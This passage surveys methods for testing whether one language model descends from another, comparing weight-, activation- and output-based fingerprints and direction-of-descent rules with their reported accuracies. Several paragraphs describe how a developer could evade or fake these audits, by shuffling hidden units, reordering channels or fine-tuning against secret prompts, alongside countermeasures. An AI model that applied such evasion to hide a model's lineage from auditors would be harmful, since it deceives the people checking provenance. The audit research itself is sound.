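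Zhu and colleagues also tested two OLMo models trained on the same data. The robust test gave p-values of 0.81 after 100 million tokens, then 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03 after 18 billion. A single 0.03 among several tests could easily be chance, but the p-values fell at every checkpoint, and longer training might have lowered them further. On the up projections, where the p-value has been proven valid, the final value was 0.82.

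Another experiment replaced each of Vicuna's 32 MLPs in turn with a new, randomly initialised MLP of twice the width, trained to imitate the old one. Testing the replacements against the corresponding MLPs in Llama-2-7B gave p-values between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻²⁶. The weakest result came from the 31st block, where the new MLP imitated the old one poorly.

Zhu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the test is hard to evade. It also means that a positive result for a single layer doesn't prove the layer inherited weights, since these MLPs inherited none. Ordinary distillation trains a student to imitate only the whole model's outputs, which should constrain its hidden units much less, but the experiment doesn't test this.

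### MDIR: a p-value from rotations

In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Ruichong Zhang and Daniel Goldstein present MDIR, which looks for a rotation that lines up the two models' residual streams. It normally needs only the embedding tables.

Let E and E′ be the rows of the two tables for the tokens that both models share. MDIR computes the singular value decomposition E′ᵀE = ASBᵀ, where A and B are rotations (possibly with reflections) and S holds the singular values. Discarding S leaves Ũ = ABᵀ, the rotation that best lines up the two tables. MDIR then finds the reordering of channels, P, that is closest to Ũ, and computes the score

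c = tr(PŨᵀ).

For identical models with n channels, c equals n. For unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein assume that every rotation is equally likely. For any one reordering fixed in advance, c then behaves much like a standard normal variable, typically between −2 and 2. The normal approximation isn't reliable for very large scores, so they use large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the probabilities of extreme events shrink. The probability of a score of at least c turns out to be roughly exp(−c²/2), and it shrinks even faster once c exceeds n/2. MDIR chooses the best of n! reorderings, so they multiply by that number:

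p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

They omit a constant factor, which makes little difference when the exponents run to thousands.

In one experiment, they deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels, gave it a different tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After the first 3.28 billion, c was 179.6. This makes c²/2 equal to 16,128, and ln(896!) is 5,199, so p is about exp(−10,929), or 10⁻⁴⁷⁴⁶. They report 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

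At 1.64 billion tokens, c was only 94.5. Half its square is 4,465, below the 5,199 needed for significance. Yet MDIR had matched 110 of the 896 channels to their original positions. A random matching gets about one right on average, and the chance of getting 110 right is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁸. MDIR's formula doesn't include this evidence because it allows for any reordering. Zhu and colleagues' row-matching test uses the stored order, so it can be much more sensitive when nobody has changed that order.

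MDIR's p-values have a weaker basis than those of the row-matching test. Zhang and Goldstein prove that all rotations are equally likely, but only for the case where the entries of one embedding table are independent normal random numbers, as they might be before training. The same could hold after training if the optimiser treated every rotation of the weights alike, but Adam, which many developers use, adjusts each coordinate separately. A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ is still overwhelming evidence of a link, but the exponent shouldn't be taken literally.

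MDIR classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. The benchmark seems fairly easy, since the standard-deviation profile detected 99% of its related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75% on AWM's benchmark. MDIR's p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B is more impressive, since Spanner missed that pair and AWM barely detected it.

### Locating the inherited parts

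Both methods can also compare every block of one model with every block of another. Zhu and colleagues ran the robust test on all 896 pairs of blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and kept the pairs with values below 0.0001. If the values behave like p-values, fewer than one of these pairs should be due to chance.

Each of the smaller model's 28 blocks matched a different block of the larger model, in the same order. Only blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, which suggests that Meta removed every sixth block, starting with block 11. Within the first block, the hidden units that Meta kept seem to come from across the whole original range.

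For Llama-3.2-1B, the robust test matched only 13 of the 16 blocks, finding no counterpart for blocks 12, 13 and 14. MDIR, which compares value matrices for this purpose, gave the same result for those 13 and traced the other three to blocks 24, 27 and 30 of the larger model. The two methods use different parts of the model, so their agreement makes the reconstruction much more credible. MDIR also correctly found that SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier Upstage model, consists of the first 24 blocks of Mistral-7B followed by Mistral-7B's last 24.

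StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines some layers from Mistral-7B with others of a different design. Zhu and colleagues applied the row-matching test separately to the matrices in its first block. The p-values were 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the query matrix and 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrix, but 0.52 for the gate projection and 0.72 for the up projection. This suggests that the developers kept Mistral's attention weights but not its MLP.

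The down projection's p-value of 10⁻⁷⁹ doesn't fit this account. This may be because its rows correspond to channels of the residual stream, not to hidden units, so a match there needn't mean that the hidden units are the same. Zhu and colleagues don't combine these results by Fisher's method, because p-values from different matrices in the same block may not be independent.

### What a low p-value proves

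A low p-value is evidence that two models share ancestry, but finding the direction of descent takes other evidence, such as a third model from the same family. A smaller p-value also doesn't mean a closer relationship, because the p-value depends on the number of units and blocks as well.

The shared ancestor may be only a random initialisation, as it is for Pythia's two 410-million-parameter runs. A positive result for such a pair would be correct, even though neither model descends from the other's trained weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random seeds on two datasets. MDIR linked the models that shared a seed, even when their training data differed, but not those that shared only the data.

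A high p-value doesn't prove independence, because the developer may have disguised the model or changed it too much for the test to detect the link.

A developer could also fake descent from a declared base by taking an unrelated model of the same shape, matching its hidden units to the base's, and storing them in the matched order. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the row-matching test would find a perfect match and give a p-value of practically zero. The two files are technically no longer independent, because the developer used one to arrange the other, but the model hasn't inherited any weights.

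An inspector can catch this by checking how similar the matched rows are. Between two sets of random rows with 4,096 numbers each, even the best matches would have cosines below about 0.1, whereas rows matched between a base model and an ordinary fine-tune would have cosines close to 1. The inspector can also shuffle the submitted model's units at random before running the robust test, which should still detect a real descendant but not the faked order.

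## Fingerprints from activations and outputs

Someone who can only send a model questions cannot test its weights. Other tests compare models' activations or only the text they produce. These tests can suggest which base model a checkpoint came from, but models trained on similar text often behave alike without sharing any weights. SeedPrints and a test based on the order of the training data have the best evidence that they can distinguish shared descent from similar training text, but both need information that outsiders often lack.

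### REEF and its false alarms

*REEF* (2024) compares two models' activations on the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The tester records the residual stream at the last token of each question, normally at layer 18, which gives a 200-row matrix for each model. The tester then compares the two matrices using CKA, the measure AWM applies to weights. Here CKA compares each model's table of similarities between questions, so the models can have different widths.

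In REEF's original experiments, Llama-2-7B's descendants had high scores and unrelated models had low ones. Zeng and colleagues found much higher scores for the 90 unrelated pairs in AWM's benchmark, with averages of 42% for the 7-billion-parameter pairs and 47% for the 13-billion. Some pairs scored above 95%, including Llama-2-13B with the independently trained OpenLLaMA-13B, at 96.2%. With false positives held to 1%, REEF detected every fine-tuned model, but only 60% of those trained by reinforcement learning and 20% of those with continued pretraining. It detected none of the pruned, upcycled or multimodal models.

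One cause is the bias in ordinary CKA, which AWM avoids by using the unbiased version. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 200 samples and 8,192 channels in which unrelated random data scored 0.976 with ordinary CKA and 0.001 with unbiased CKA.

The correction helps much less with real models. Tang and colleagues ran REEF on the base and instruct versions of seven models. Unbiased CKA lowered the average score for unrelated pairs only from 0.72 to 0.65, and for related pairs from 0.84 to 0.80. The two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues treat as unrelated, and 0.674 against its own instruct version.

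Unrelated models score highly because they learn from similar text. Suppose the prompts were "The capital of France is", "The capital of Italy is" and a line of computer code. Any competent model must predict similar continuations for the two sentences about capitals and a different one for the code, so the table of similarities has much the same pattern in every such model, whatever its starting weights.

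Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights of their seven models with random ones to check whether architecture alone could explain the high scores. The average unbiased CKA was 0.46 for the untrained models and 0.69 for the trained ones, so training accounts for much of the similarity but not all. Prompts with similar wording probably produce similar activations even in an untrained network.

REEF is more useful for ranking candidate sources than for deciding whether two models are related. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a rerun on 34 models in which the correct source ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21.

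### Patterns across tokens and layers

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow a technique from brain imaging to make a functional network fingerprint. It has four steps:

1. Run ten passages of text through both models and record the output of a block at every token.
2. In each model, use independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources, to find 64 groups of channels that tend to be active together.
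3. Average each group's activity at every token, which gives a curve that rises and falls over the passage.
4. Compute the rank correlation between every curve in one model and every curve in the other, average over the passages, and keep the highest of the 4,096 results.

Liu and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong.

| Pair | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | parent and fine-tune | 0.95 |
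| Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma | descendants of one model | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna v1.5 | descendants of one model | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B (instruct versions) | same developer, different generations | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | parent and enlarged descendant | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B (instruct versions) | same developer, different sizes | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B | different developers | 0.38 |
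| Llama-2-7B-chat and Amber | independent, same architecture | 0.30 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | independent, same architecture | 0.21 |

The low scores for Amber and OpenLLaMA show that sharing an architecture isn't enough to produce a match, though their developers also used different training data. The two Qwen pairs are more worrying because they score about the same as SOLAR, which did start from Mistral's weights. Liu and colleagues count the Qwen scores as successes because they want to identify a model's family. In a lineage test, these pairs would probably be false positives, since models of different sizes or generations usually share data and methods but no weights.

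Liu and colleagues also computed CKA for comparison, and got 0.42 for Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B. Zeng and colleagues got 0.95 for the base Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. CKA scores evidently depend heavily on the set-up, so a threshold from one experiment may be useless in another.

Tang and colleagues propose a different fingerprint, TrFP, which describes how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. For each prompt and layer, they compute the size of the layer's change relative to the stream, how much this differs from the previous layer, and how far the stream has moved from its starting point. For example, if the stream goes from (3, 4) to (3, 7), its length before the change is 5 and the change has length 3, so the relative change is 0.6. Reordering the channels doesn't affect any of these numbers.

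TrFP then subtracts each layer's average over the prompts, since a shared baseline would otherwise inflate the scores. It compares models by cosine similarity. With a threshold of 0.5, it classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. Some of the unrelated pairs match a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a version of Qwen2.5-14B, which is some evidence that the method can separate models from the same series. But all 672 pairs come from seven model families, which form only 21 pairs of families.

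### Traces of the random initialisation

A model prefers some tokens to others before it has learned anything. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens. About 20% of the vocabulary accounted for 80% of its predictions, and models with other random initialisations favoured other tokens. Training reshapes these preferences almost completely, but a correlation of about 0.006 with the untrained model remained. This is too small to detect in a single token, so the test combines many:

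1. Feed both models the same random vectors in place of token embeddings, so that no input can resemble the training text.
2. Find the outputs with the lowest average scores in each model, and keep those that are on both lists. (An output can be a token's score or a channel of the final residual stream.)
3. For each of these outputs, compute the rank correlation between the two models across the inputs.
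4. Test whether the correlations are higher than those between two sets of random numbers.

Tong and colleagues trained small models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the initialisation. The test found no link between these models, and the lowest p-value was 0.21. When they compared each trained model with its own untrained version, every p-value was below 0.01.

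SeedPrints still linked a model to its original after further training on computer code, while the standard-deviation profile scored the pair only 0.49. SeedPrints correctly found no link for a model with a different seed that was further trained on children's stories, but the profile scored it 0.95. This is good evidence that SeedPrints detects a model's initialisation rather than its training data, though the models had only 12 layers and about 10 billion tokens of initial training.

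SeedPrints was nearly perfect on LeafBench, the benchmark on which MDIR made no errors, but that benchmark seems fairly easy. Its p-values are also less well founded than those from Zhu and colleagues' row-matching test, because they depend on the assumption that unrelated models' outputs are no more correlated than random numbers.

As with MDIR, a positive result may mean only that two models share a random seed. The tester also has to feed vectors directly into the model, which commercial services don't normally allow. If a developer had reordered the channels of the residual stream, the same vector would represent different inputs to the two models, so the test would probably fail unless the tester first matched the channels, as AWM does.

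### Agreement on the next token

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' outputs. The tester gives the suspect and the candidate parent the same random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". The score is the share of prompts on which both models give the same next token.

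Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so Nikolić and colleagues compare the suspect with control models that are clearly not its ancestors. If the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control, they conclude that it descends from the candidate. They use a z-test for each control and tighten the thresholds to allow for running several tests.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%. Then z is 2.26 and the p-value is 0.012. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, z is 7.15 and the p-value is below one in a trillion. This p-value shows that the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles the controls. Unlike the p-values in Zhu and colleagues' tests, it doesn't show that independent models would rarely produce such a gap. If the suspect and candidate are unrelated medical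 models and the controls are general ones, more prompts will make the false positive look more certain.

Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Precision, the share of positive results that were correct, was 90–95%, and recall, the share of true descendants that the test found, was 80–90%. Li and colleagues later ran the same output-based test, and their results amount to a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 91.3%. That precision depends partly on how many of the pairs they tested were related. If only one pair in 1,000 were related, the same error rates would give a precision of about 69%.

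In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues give a counterexample. They compared several models with Pythia-1.4B, using the controls from one of Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks.

| Model | Relationship to Pythia-1.4B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on instructions | descendant | 82.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | independent, nearly the same data | 79.8% |
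| Fine-tune on software documentation | descendant | 77.1% |
| Phi-2, the closest control | independent | 64.5% |

The test would link the two independent Pythia models with a p-value of about 0.00001. Kuditipudi and colleagues took the prompts from Pythia's training text, which may have raised the agreement. Even so, Pythia-1.4B agreed with the independent model more often than with one of its own descendants.

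### Prompts built to identify one base

Random prompts mostly show what models have in common. LLMPrint, the method of Hu and colleagues, instead uses prompts designed to give the base model a slight, arbitrary preference for one token of a given pair, such as "apple" over "chair". Each prompt begins "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a string that an optimiser chooses.

If g is the difference between the base's scores for the two tokens, the optimiser tries to minimise

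−ln σ(g) + α|g|,

where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) and α is a positive constant. The left-hand term rewards a preference for the chosen token, and the right-hand term penalises a strong one. For α below 0.5, the minimum is where σ(g) = 1 − α. With α = 0.25, for example, the chosen token is three times as likely as the other. A further term stops other tokens from crowding out the pair. An unrelated model has no particular reason to share such a narrow preference, while a descendant should often keep it.

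The fingerprint consists of about 300 prompts. With grey-box access, the tester reads the probabilities of the two tokens. With black-box access, the tester sends each prompt about 100 times and counts the answers. To estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, the tester uses models that don't descend from the base, then sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above their average agreement.

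Hu and colleagues tested five bases with 463 post-trained and 230 quantised variants. The table shows the range across the bases.

| Access | Post-trained variants detected | Quantised variants detected | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | 90–97% | 88–96% | 0.6% |
| Black-box | 87–96% | 81–98% | 1.5% |

The method mostly missed models that had become much worse at general tasks. For Llama-3-8B with black-box access, an earlier method called TRAP detected 60% of post-trained variants but had a 50% false positive rate.

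All the unrelated models were variants of the other bases, so the low false positive rates may not hold for an independent model trained on the same data. The prompts must also stay secret, because a developer who knows them can fine-tune the model to reverse its preferences. Building a set of prompts for an 8-billion-parameter base takes about 60 GPU-hours, but checking a suspect takes 14 seconds with grey-box access and 28 minutes with black-box access.

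### Token overlap and family trees

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how the similarity between two models varies with their relationship. They gave 32 models 250 prompts about facts, code and mathematics, and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens near its last layer. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If the lists share 12 tokens, they contain 28 different tokens in total, so the score is 12/28, or 0.43.

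Some tokens are likely after almost any prompt, so Wu and colleagues also measured the overlap between the models' answers to different prompts and subtracted it.

| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, no shared weights (Pythia) | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same series, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
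| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The Pythia models shared data but no weights, yet they scored higher than three real descendants did against their bases. Those descendants had been through extensive distillation, and ordinary fine-tunes can score higher. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruct version, for example, scored 0.81.

Other models trained on the Pile, Pythia's training text, confirm the effect of data. RWKV-4-Pile had a corrected overlap of 0.43 with Pythia at the final output, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship. RWKV isn't a transformer, so it couldn't have started from Pythia's weights. After only 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25, although the right answer was among the 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of factual prompts.

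TokenPrint can still narrow down the candidates. When Wu and colleagues ranked 33 models by similarity to each of five R1 distillations, the true base was in the top two every time but came first only once. The method also works fairly well without internal activations. Using only the five most likely output tokens, it distinguished pairs of models in the same group from other pairs with an AUC of 0.87.

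PhyloLM, which Yax and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses similar comparisons to draw a family tree. It measures how similar the outputs of every pair of models are, converts the similarities to distances and groups the closest models into branches. Wu and colleagues tested a measure based on PhyloLM's, which adds up

√(P_A(t) P_B(t))

over all tokens t, where P_A and P_B are the two models' probabilities for the next token. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no tokens in common score 0. On 26 models, this measure had an AUC of 0.77 for identifying pairs in the same group, compared with 0.94 for TokenPrint's overlap.

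A branch of such a tree shows that some models behave more like each other than like the rest, but not why. Tree-building methods produce a tree from any table of distances, even if none of the models share weights. This fits Ritch's finding that PhyloLM put unrelated models from one lab close together.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids the problem of shared data by using the order in which the base saw it. Language models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones, and a descendant inherits some of this pattern. The test has four steps:

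1. Take a random sample of the base's training examples and record when each one appeared.
2. Measure how likely the suspect finds each example.
3. Subtract the corresponding figure for an independent reference model, since some text is easy for any model to predict.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the results and the training order.

Developers normally shuffle their training data. If the suspect is independent of the base's training run, every order was equally likely, and the true order should fit the suspect no better than a random one. The p-value is therefore exact for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test, although here the tester shuffles the order of the training examples instead of the hidden units. The p-value is exact whatever the examples are, even if the suspect also trained on them.

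The correlations are only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a million examples, correlations due to chance have a standard deviation of 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of at most 10⁻⁸. They also tested two models against the order of Pythia-12B-deduped's training data. Pythia-12B-deduped had a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵⁸, while Pythia-12B, which was trained independently on nearly the same text, had a p-value of 0.95. The test still detected an OLMo model after 2.3 trillion tokens of further training, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

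The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. Pythia-2.8B-deduped showed no link to its documented training data order, but the p-value for the order used with the duplicated version was 10⁻⁶⁰.

The main obstacle is that the tester needs the base's training examples in the order they were used. Pythia and OLMo have public training data, but most developers keep theirs secret, so an outsider couldn't run the test for a base such as Qwen2.5-7B. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tester would also need to know that the record was genuine, because a dishonest accuser could sort examples by how well the suspect predicts them and present the result as the training order.

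Querying the suspect model is a smaller problem. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that 64 million tokens would usually be enough for the test, which would cost $179 with GPT-4.1 mini at May 2025 prices. The test can also work without token probabilities. For OLMo-7B, sampling one token after each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016.

### Distillation and descent

Distillation makes behaviour even harder to interpret, because the student learns to imitate its teacher directly. In the TokenPrint experiment, the closest match to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was another student of R1 built on a different Qwen base. Their shared teacher may have influenced the match more than the inherited weights did.

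Most evaluations don't show whether a method can distinguish distillation from descent. Tang and colleagues and LeafBench both count distilled models as related to their sources. Many well-known distilled models, including DeepSeek's, also start from the weights of a public base model. A proper test needs distilled models that start from new random weights, like the three that Thakur and Khoury used to check their centred residual signature.

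SeedPrints should pass such a test, because the student would have a different initialisation. Its success with models trained on identical data supports this, but imitating a teacher's outputs could make two models more alike than shared data does. LLMPrint might also pass, since ordinary distillation data wouldn't include its strange prompts. This argument is plausible but needs an experiment on real students to confirm it.

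A low p-value from the training-order test rules out shared data as the explanation, but not distillation. The test's exact p-value is for the hypothesis that a model is completely independent of the base's training run, and a distilled student isn't, because it learned from text that the base produced. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that such text can itself carry traces of the training order. In one experiment with Pythia-6.9B-deduped, they needed several hundred thousand tokens or more to detect them.

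A tester with only black-box access can reduce the risk by choosing better controls. Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls with similar abilities to the candidate. If the suspect may have been trained on R1's outputs, the tester should also include models trained on those outputs but built from other bases. If the suspect still agrees more with its declared base than with any of these models, a shared teacher is a less likely explanation for the agreement. Comparing weights directly is more reliable when the tester has access to them.

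### Self-identification

A chatbot's answer "I am Qwen" is only weak evidence that it descends from Qwen. It may have inherited the answer from its base, but it could also have learned it by distillation from Qwen or from chatbot conversations in web text. A developer can also easily change the answer with a little fine-tuning or a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The name therefore can't confirm or disprove a declared base, but an unexpected one, such as Rio 3.5 identifying itself as Nex, is a good reason to compare the weights.

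## Telling the parent from other relatives

Witness Overlap compares two related checkpoints with a third from the same family to determine which of the two came first. It is the most accurate method for doing this from weights, and it identified the correct parent in 95.3% of its tests on language models. However, the result depends on an assumption about where the third checkpoint came from.

### Why one score is not enough

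The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. It also can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. Suppose two fine-tunes of one base move 3 and 4 units away from it, at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, they are 5 units apart. A parent and child can also be 5 units apart, if training moved the child that far.

Comparing several distances helps. In this example the base is closer to each fine-tune than they are to each other, so it lies between them. But the middle model isn't always the oldest. If a developer turns a base into a chat model and then the chat model into a medical model, the chat model lies in the middle, and the distances would be the same if the medical model had come first. A tester who knows which checkpoint is oldest can work outwards from it, but otherwise needs another clue.

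### Outliers and norms

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use weight distance to decide which models to link, and extreme weights to decide which came first. Their method, MoTHer, measures how extreme a layer's weights are by their kurtosis,

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where w is a weight, μ is the layer's mean and E is the average over the layer. The weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −2, 0, 0 and 2 have a kurtosis of 2. MoTHer adds up the values for all the layers it uses.

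Horwitz and colleagues found that the kurtosis of a model's weights usually rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs more varied weights for broad data than for one narrow task. So a parent should have higher kurtosis than a model fine-tuned from it. Their method, MoTHer, adds a penalty to the distance between two models if the link between them breaks this rule. It then finds the tree with the smallest total distance, including penalties.

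On 105 fully fine-tuned image models from five bases, MoTHer got both the link and its direction right 94% of the time. Accuracy was 79% on a deeper tree of 121 models. For LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to some of its layers, MoTHer replaces the distance between two models with the rank of the difference between their weights.

The tester has to know whether each step was more like pretraining or fine-tuning, because the kurtosis rule reverses between the two. Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treating the later versions as further pretraining. It recovered all but one of the links. Under the fine-tuning rule, the same kurtosis values would have implied the opposite direction of descent. When a checkpoint's history is unknown, the kind of training is often one of the things the tester is trying to find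 out.

*Neural Phylogeny* (Yu and Wang, 2025) uses a simpler rule, taking the model with the smaller norm as the parent. An update at right angles to the existing weights makes the weight vector longer, again by Pythagoras's theorem. The proof covers very wide networks trained with a squared-error loss. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and the proof allows for it only if it is mild.

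An update of 15%, typical of large-scale supervised fine-tuning, would lengthen the vector by about 1.1%. An update of 0.1%, typical of reinforcement learning, would lengthen it by one part in two million, and weight decay could easily cancel that.

The rule found the right direction for 95–97% of Stable Diffusion pairs and 89% of Llama 2 pairs, but only 58% of Llama 3 pairs. Guessing would get 50%. Yu and Wang used a tenth of the models to choose which weights to measure, so a tester would need some pairs whose direction is already known.

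*Stemma*, a research prototype for tracing descent, provides a counterexample: across eight tensors, the norm fell by about 1.7% from Qwen2.5-0.5B to its instruct version, but rose by about 1.1% from SmolLM2-135M to its instruct version. Stemma works better on changes that are hard to undo. It gave the right direction for all seven pairs in which one model was a quantised, pruned or vocabulary-extended version of the other, but abstained on three pairs separated only by ordinary training.

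Li and colleagues compared both rules on 160 parent–child pairs of language models. The kurtosis rule correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of pairs, and the norm rule in 76.9%. On the 30 pairs in which the child had preference tuning or reinforcement learning, kurtosis was right for 53.3% and the norm for 66.7%. Each rule identified the base model in only three of the 16 families.

### Witness Overlap

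Li and colleagues' method compares the directions from one checkpoint to others. The directions from a parent to its separate fine-tunes are usually nearly unrelated, because the fine-tunes learned different things. If the starting point is instead one of the fine-tunes, the directions to the parent and the other fine-tunes are similar, because reaching any of them involves reversing the starting checkpoint's own update.

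To compare checkpoints A and B, the tester chooses a witness, W, from the same family. The overlap at A is

overlap(A; B, W) = ⟨B − A, W − A⟩ / (‖B − A‖ ‖W − A‖),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. This is the cosine of the angle at A between the directions to B and to W. The tester computes it for each attention and MLP matrix and averages the results, then does the same at B. The checkpoint with the lower overlap is the predicted parent.

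Suppose models had only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0), the child at (1, 0) and the witness at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the child and the witness are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. From the child, the directions to the parent and the witness are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), so their overlap is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the overlap averaged 0.02 at parents and 0.55 at children.

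A second version of the score compares only the 16 strongest directions of each update. To find a family's base, the tester averages the overlap at each checkpoint over every pair of other checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint with the lowest average.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on 176 language models, made up of 16 bases and 160 descendants.

| Task | Cosine | 16 strongest directions |
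|---|---|---|
| Direction, supervised fine-tunes | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Direction, preference tuning or reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| Direction, all descendants | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Direction, averaging all available witnesses | 99.4% | 100% |
| Finding the base of a family | 93.8% | 100% |

The top three rows use one witness at a time and cover 1,542 pair-witness combinations. The results for finding the base are less impressive than they look, because choosing the checkpoint with the smallest average distance to the others also found 13 of the 16 bases. That method worked because each family consisted of a base and models listed as its direct descendants.

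### Lightly trained descendants

Li and colleagues also worked out when the rule should succeed. Let u be the update that turns the parent into the child, and v the update that turns the parent into the witness. Let ρ be the cosine between u and v, and λ the length of u divided by the length of v. The overlap at the parent is ρ.

From the child, the parent lies in direction −u and the witness in direction v − u. Their dot product is ‖u‖² − ⟨u, v⟩, and dividing by the two lengths gives the overlap at the child:

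(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

This is higher than ρ exactly when ρ is less than λ/2. The table shows what happens when ρ is 0.05.

| Size of child's update relative to witness's | Overlap at parent | Overlap at child | Predicted parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.05 | 0.995 | correct |
| equal | 0.05 | 0.69 | correct |
| one tenth | 0.05 | 0.05 | none |
| one twentieth | 0.05 | 0.00 | wrong |

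Lightly trained children are therefore the hardest to place. If reinforcement learning moved the child by 0.1% and supervised fine-tuning moved the witness by 15%, λ would be about 0.007, and the rule would fail if ρ were above about 0.003. The median ρ in Li and colleagues' data was 0.0006, so the rule would often still work, but ρ was at least 0.025 in a tenth of the combinations, which is high enough for the rule to fail.

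One error involved a preference-tuned version of Pythia-410M and a witness whose update was 45 times as large. The cosine between the updates was only 0.014, but the formula gives an even lower overlap at the child, 0.008. This helps explain why accuracy was lower for preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

The tester can reduce the problem by choosing a witness that has changed little, which makes λ larger, or by averaging several witnesses. But nothing helps if the child is practically a copy of its parent. One supposed fine-tune of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct had changed so little that the witnesses' updates were up to 500 million times as large.

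### Choosing the witness

The formula assumes that the witness branched off from the parent. If it branched off from the child, the rule gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, this happens when the medical model is the witness for comparing the base and the chat model. Measured from the chat model, the base and the medical model lie in unrelated directions, so the overlap is about 0. Measured from the base, the medical model lies partly in the direction of the chat model, so the overlap is about 0.71 if the two updates are equal in size. Because the overlap is lower at the chat model, the rule would wrongly give the chat model as the parent of the base.

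The direction of descent comes from the assumption that the witness branched off from the parent, whichever of the other two checkpoints that is. It can't be inferred from the geometry alone, because a tester could compute each cosine from the three distances between the checkpoints, and those distances don't depend on which model came first.

Li and colleagues chose model families that favour this assumption, because every witness was listed as another child of the base. Several bases were themselves fine-tuned models, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. If that family had also included the original Llama-3.2-1B, the method would probably still have picked the instruct version as the root, because most of the family descends from it.

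An inspector therefore learns little by using a fine-tune of the declared base as a witness, because the declared base would then look like the parent even if it were really a sibling or a child of the submitted model. Rival candidates for the parent make better witnesses. If the submitted model descends directly from the declared base, the overlap at the declared base should be close to zero for each rival. A high overlap suggests that the submitted model and the rival share some training that the declared base doesn't have.

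The weights must also be in the same order, so a developer could defeat the test by shuffling hidden units unless the tester matched them up again. Processing several descendants in the same way can make the test less accurate too. When Li and colleagues removed the smallest 10% of weights from every descendant of GPT-2 but not from GPT-2 itself, the cosine version's accuracy with one witness fell from 88% to 53%, probably because all the updates then included many of the same deletions.

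Adding random noise to the child, by contrast, raised accuracy to 100%. Noise moves the child further from the rest of the family, which makes it look more like a child, so the gain isn't really evidence of robustness. For the same reason, adding enough noise to the parent would reverse the answer.

### Siblings and chains

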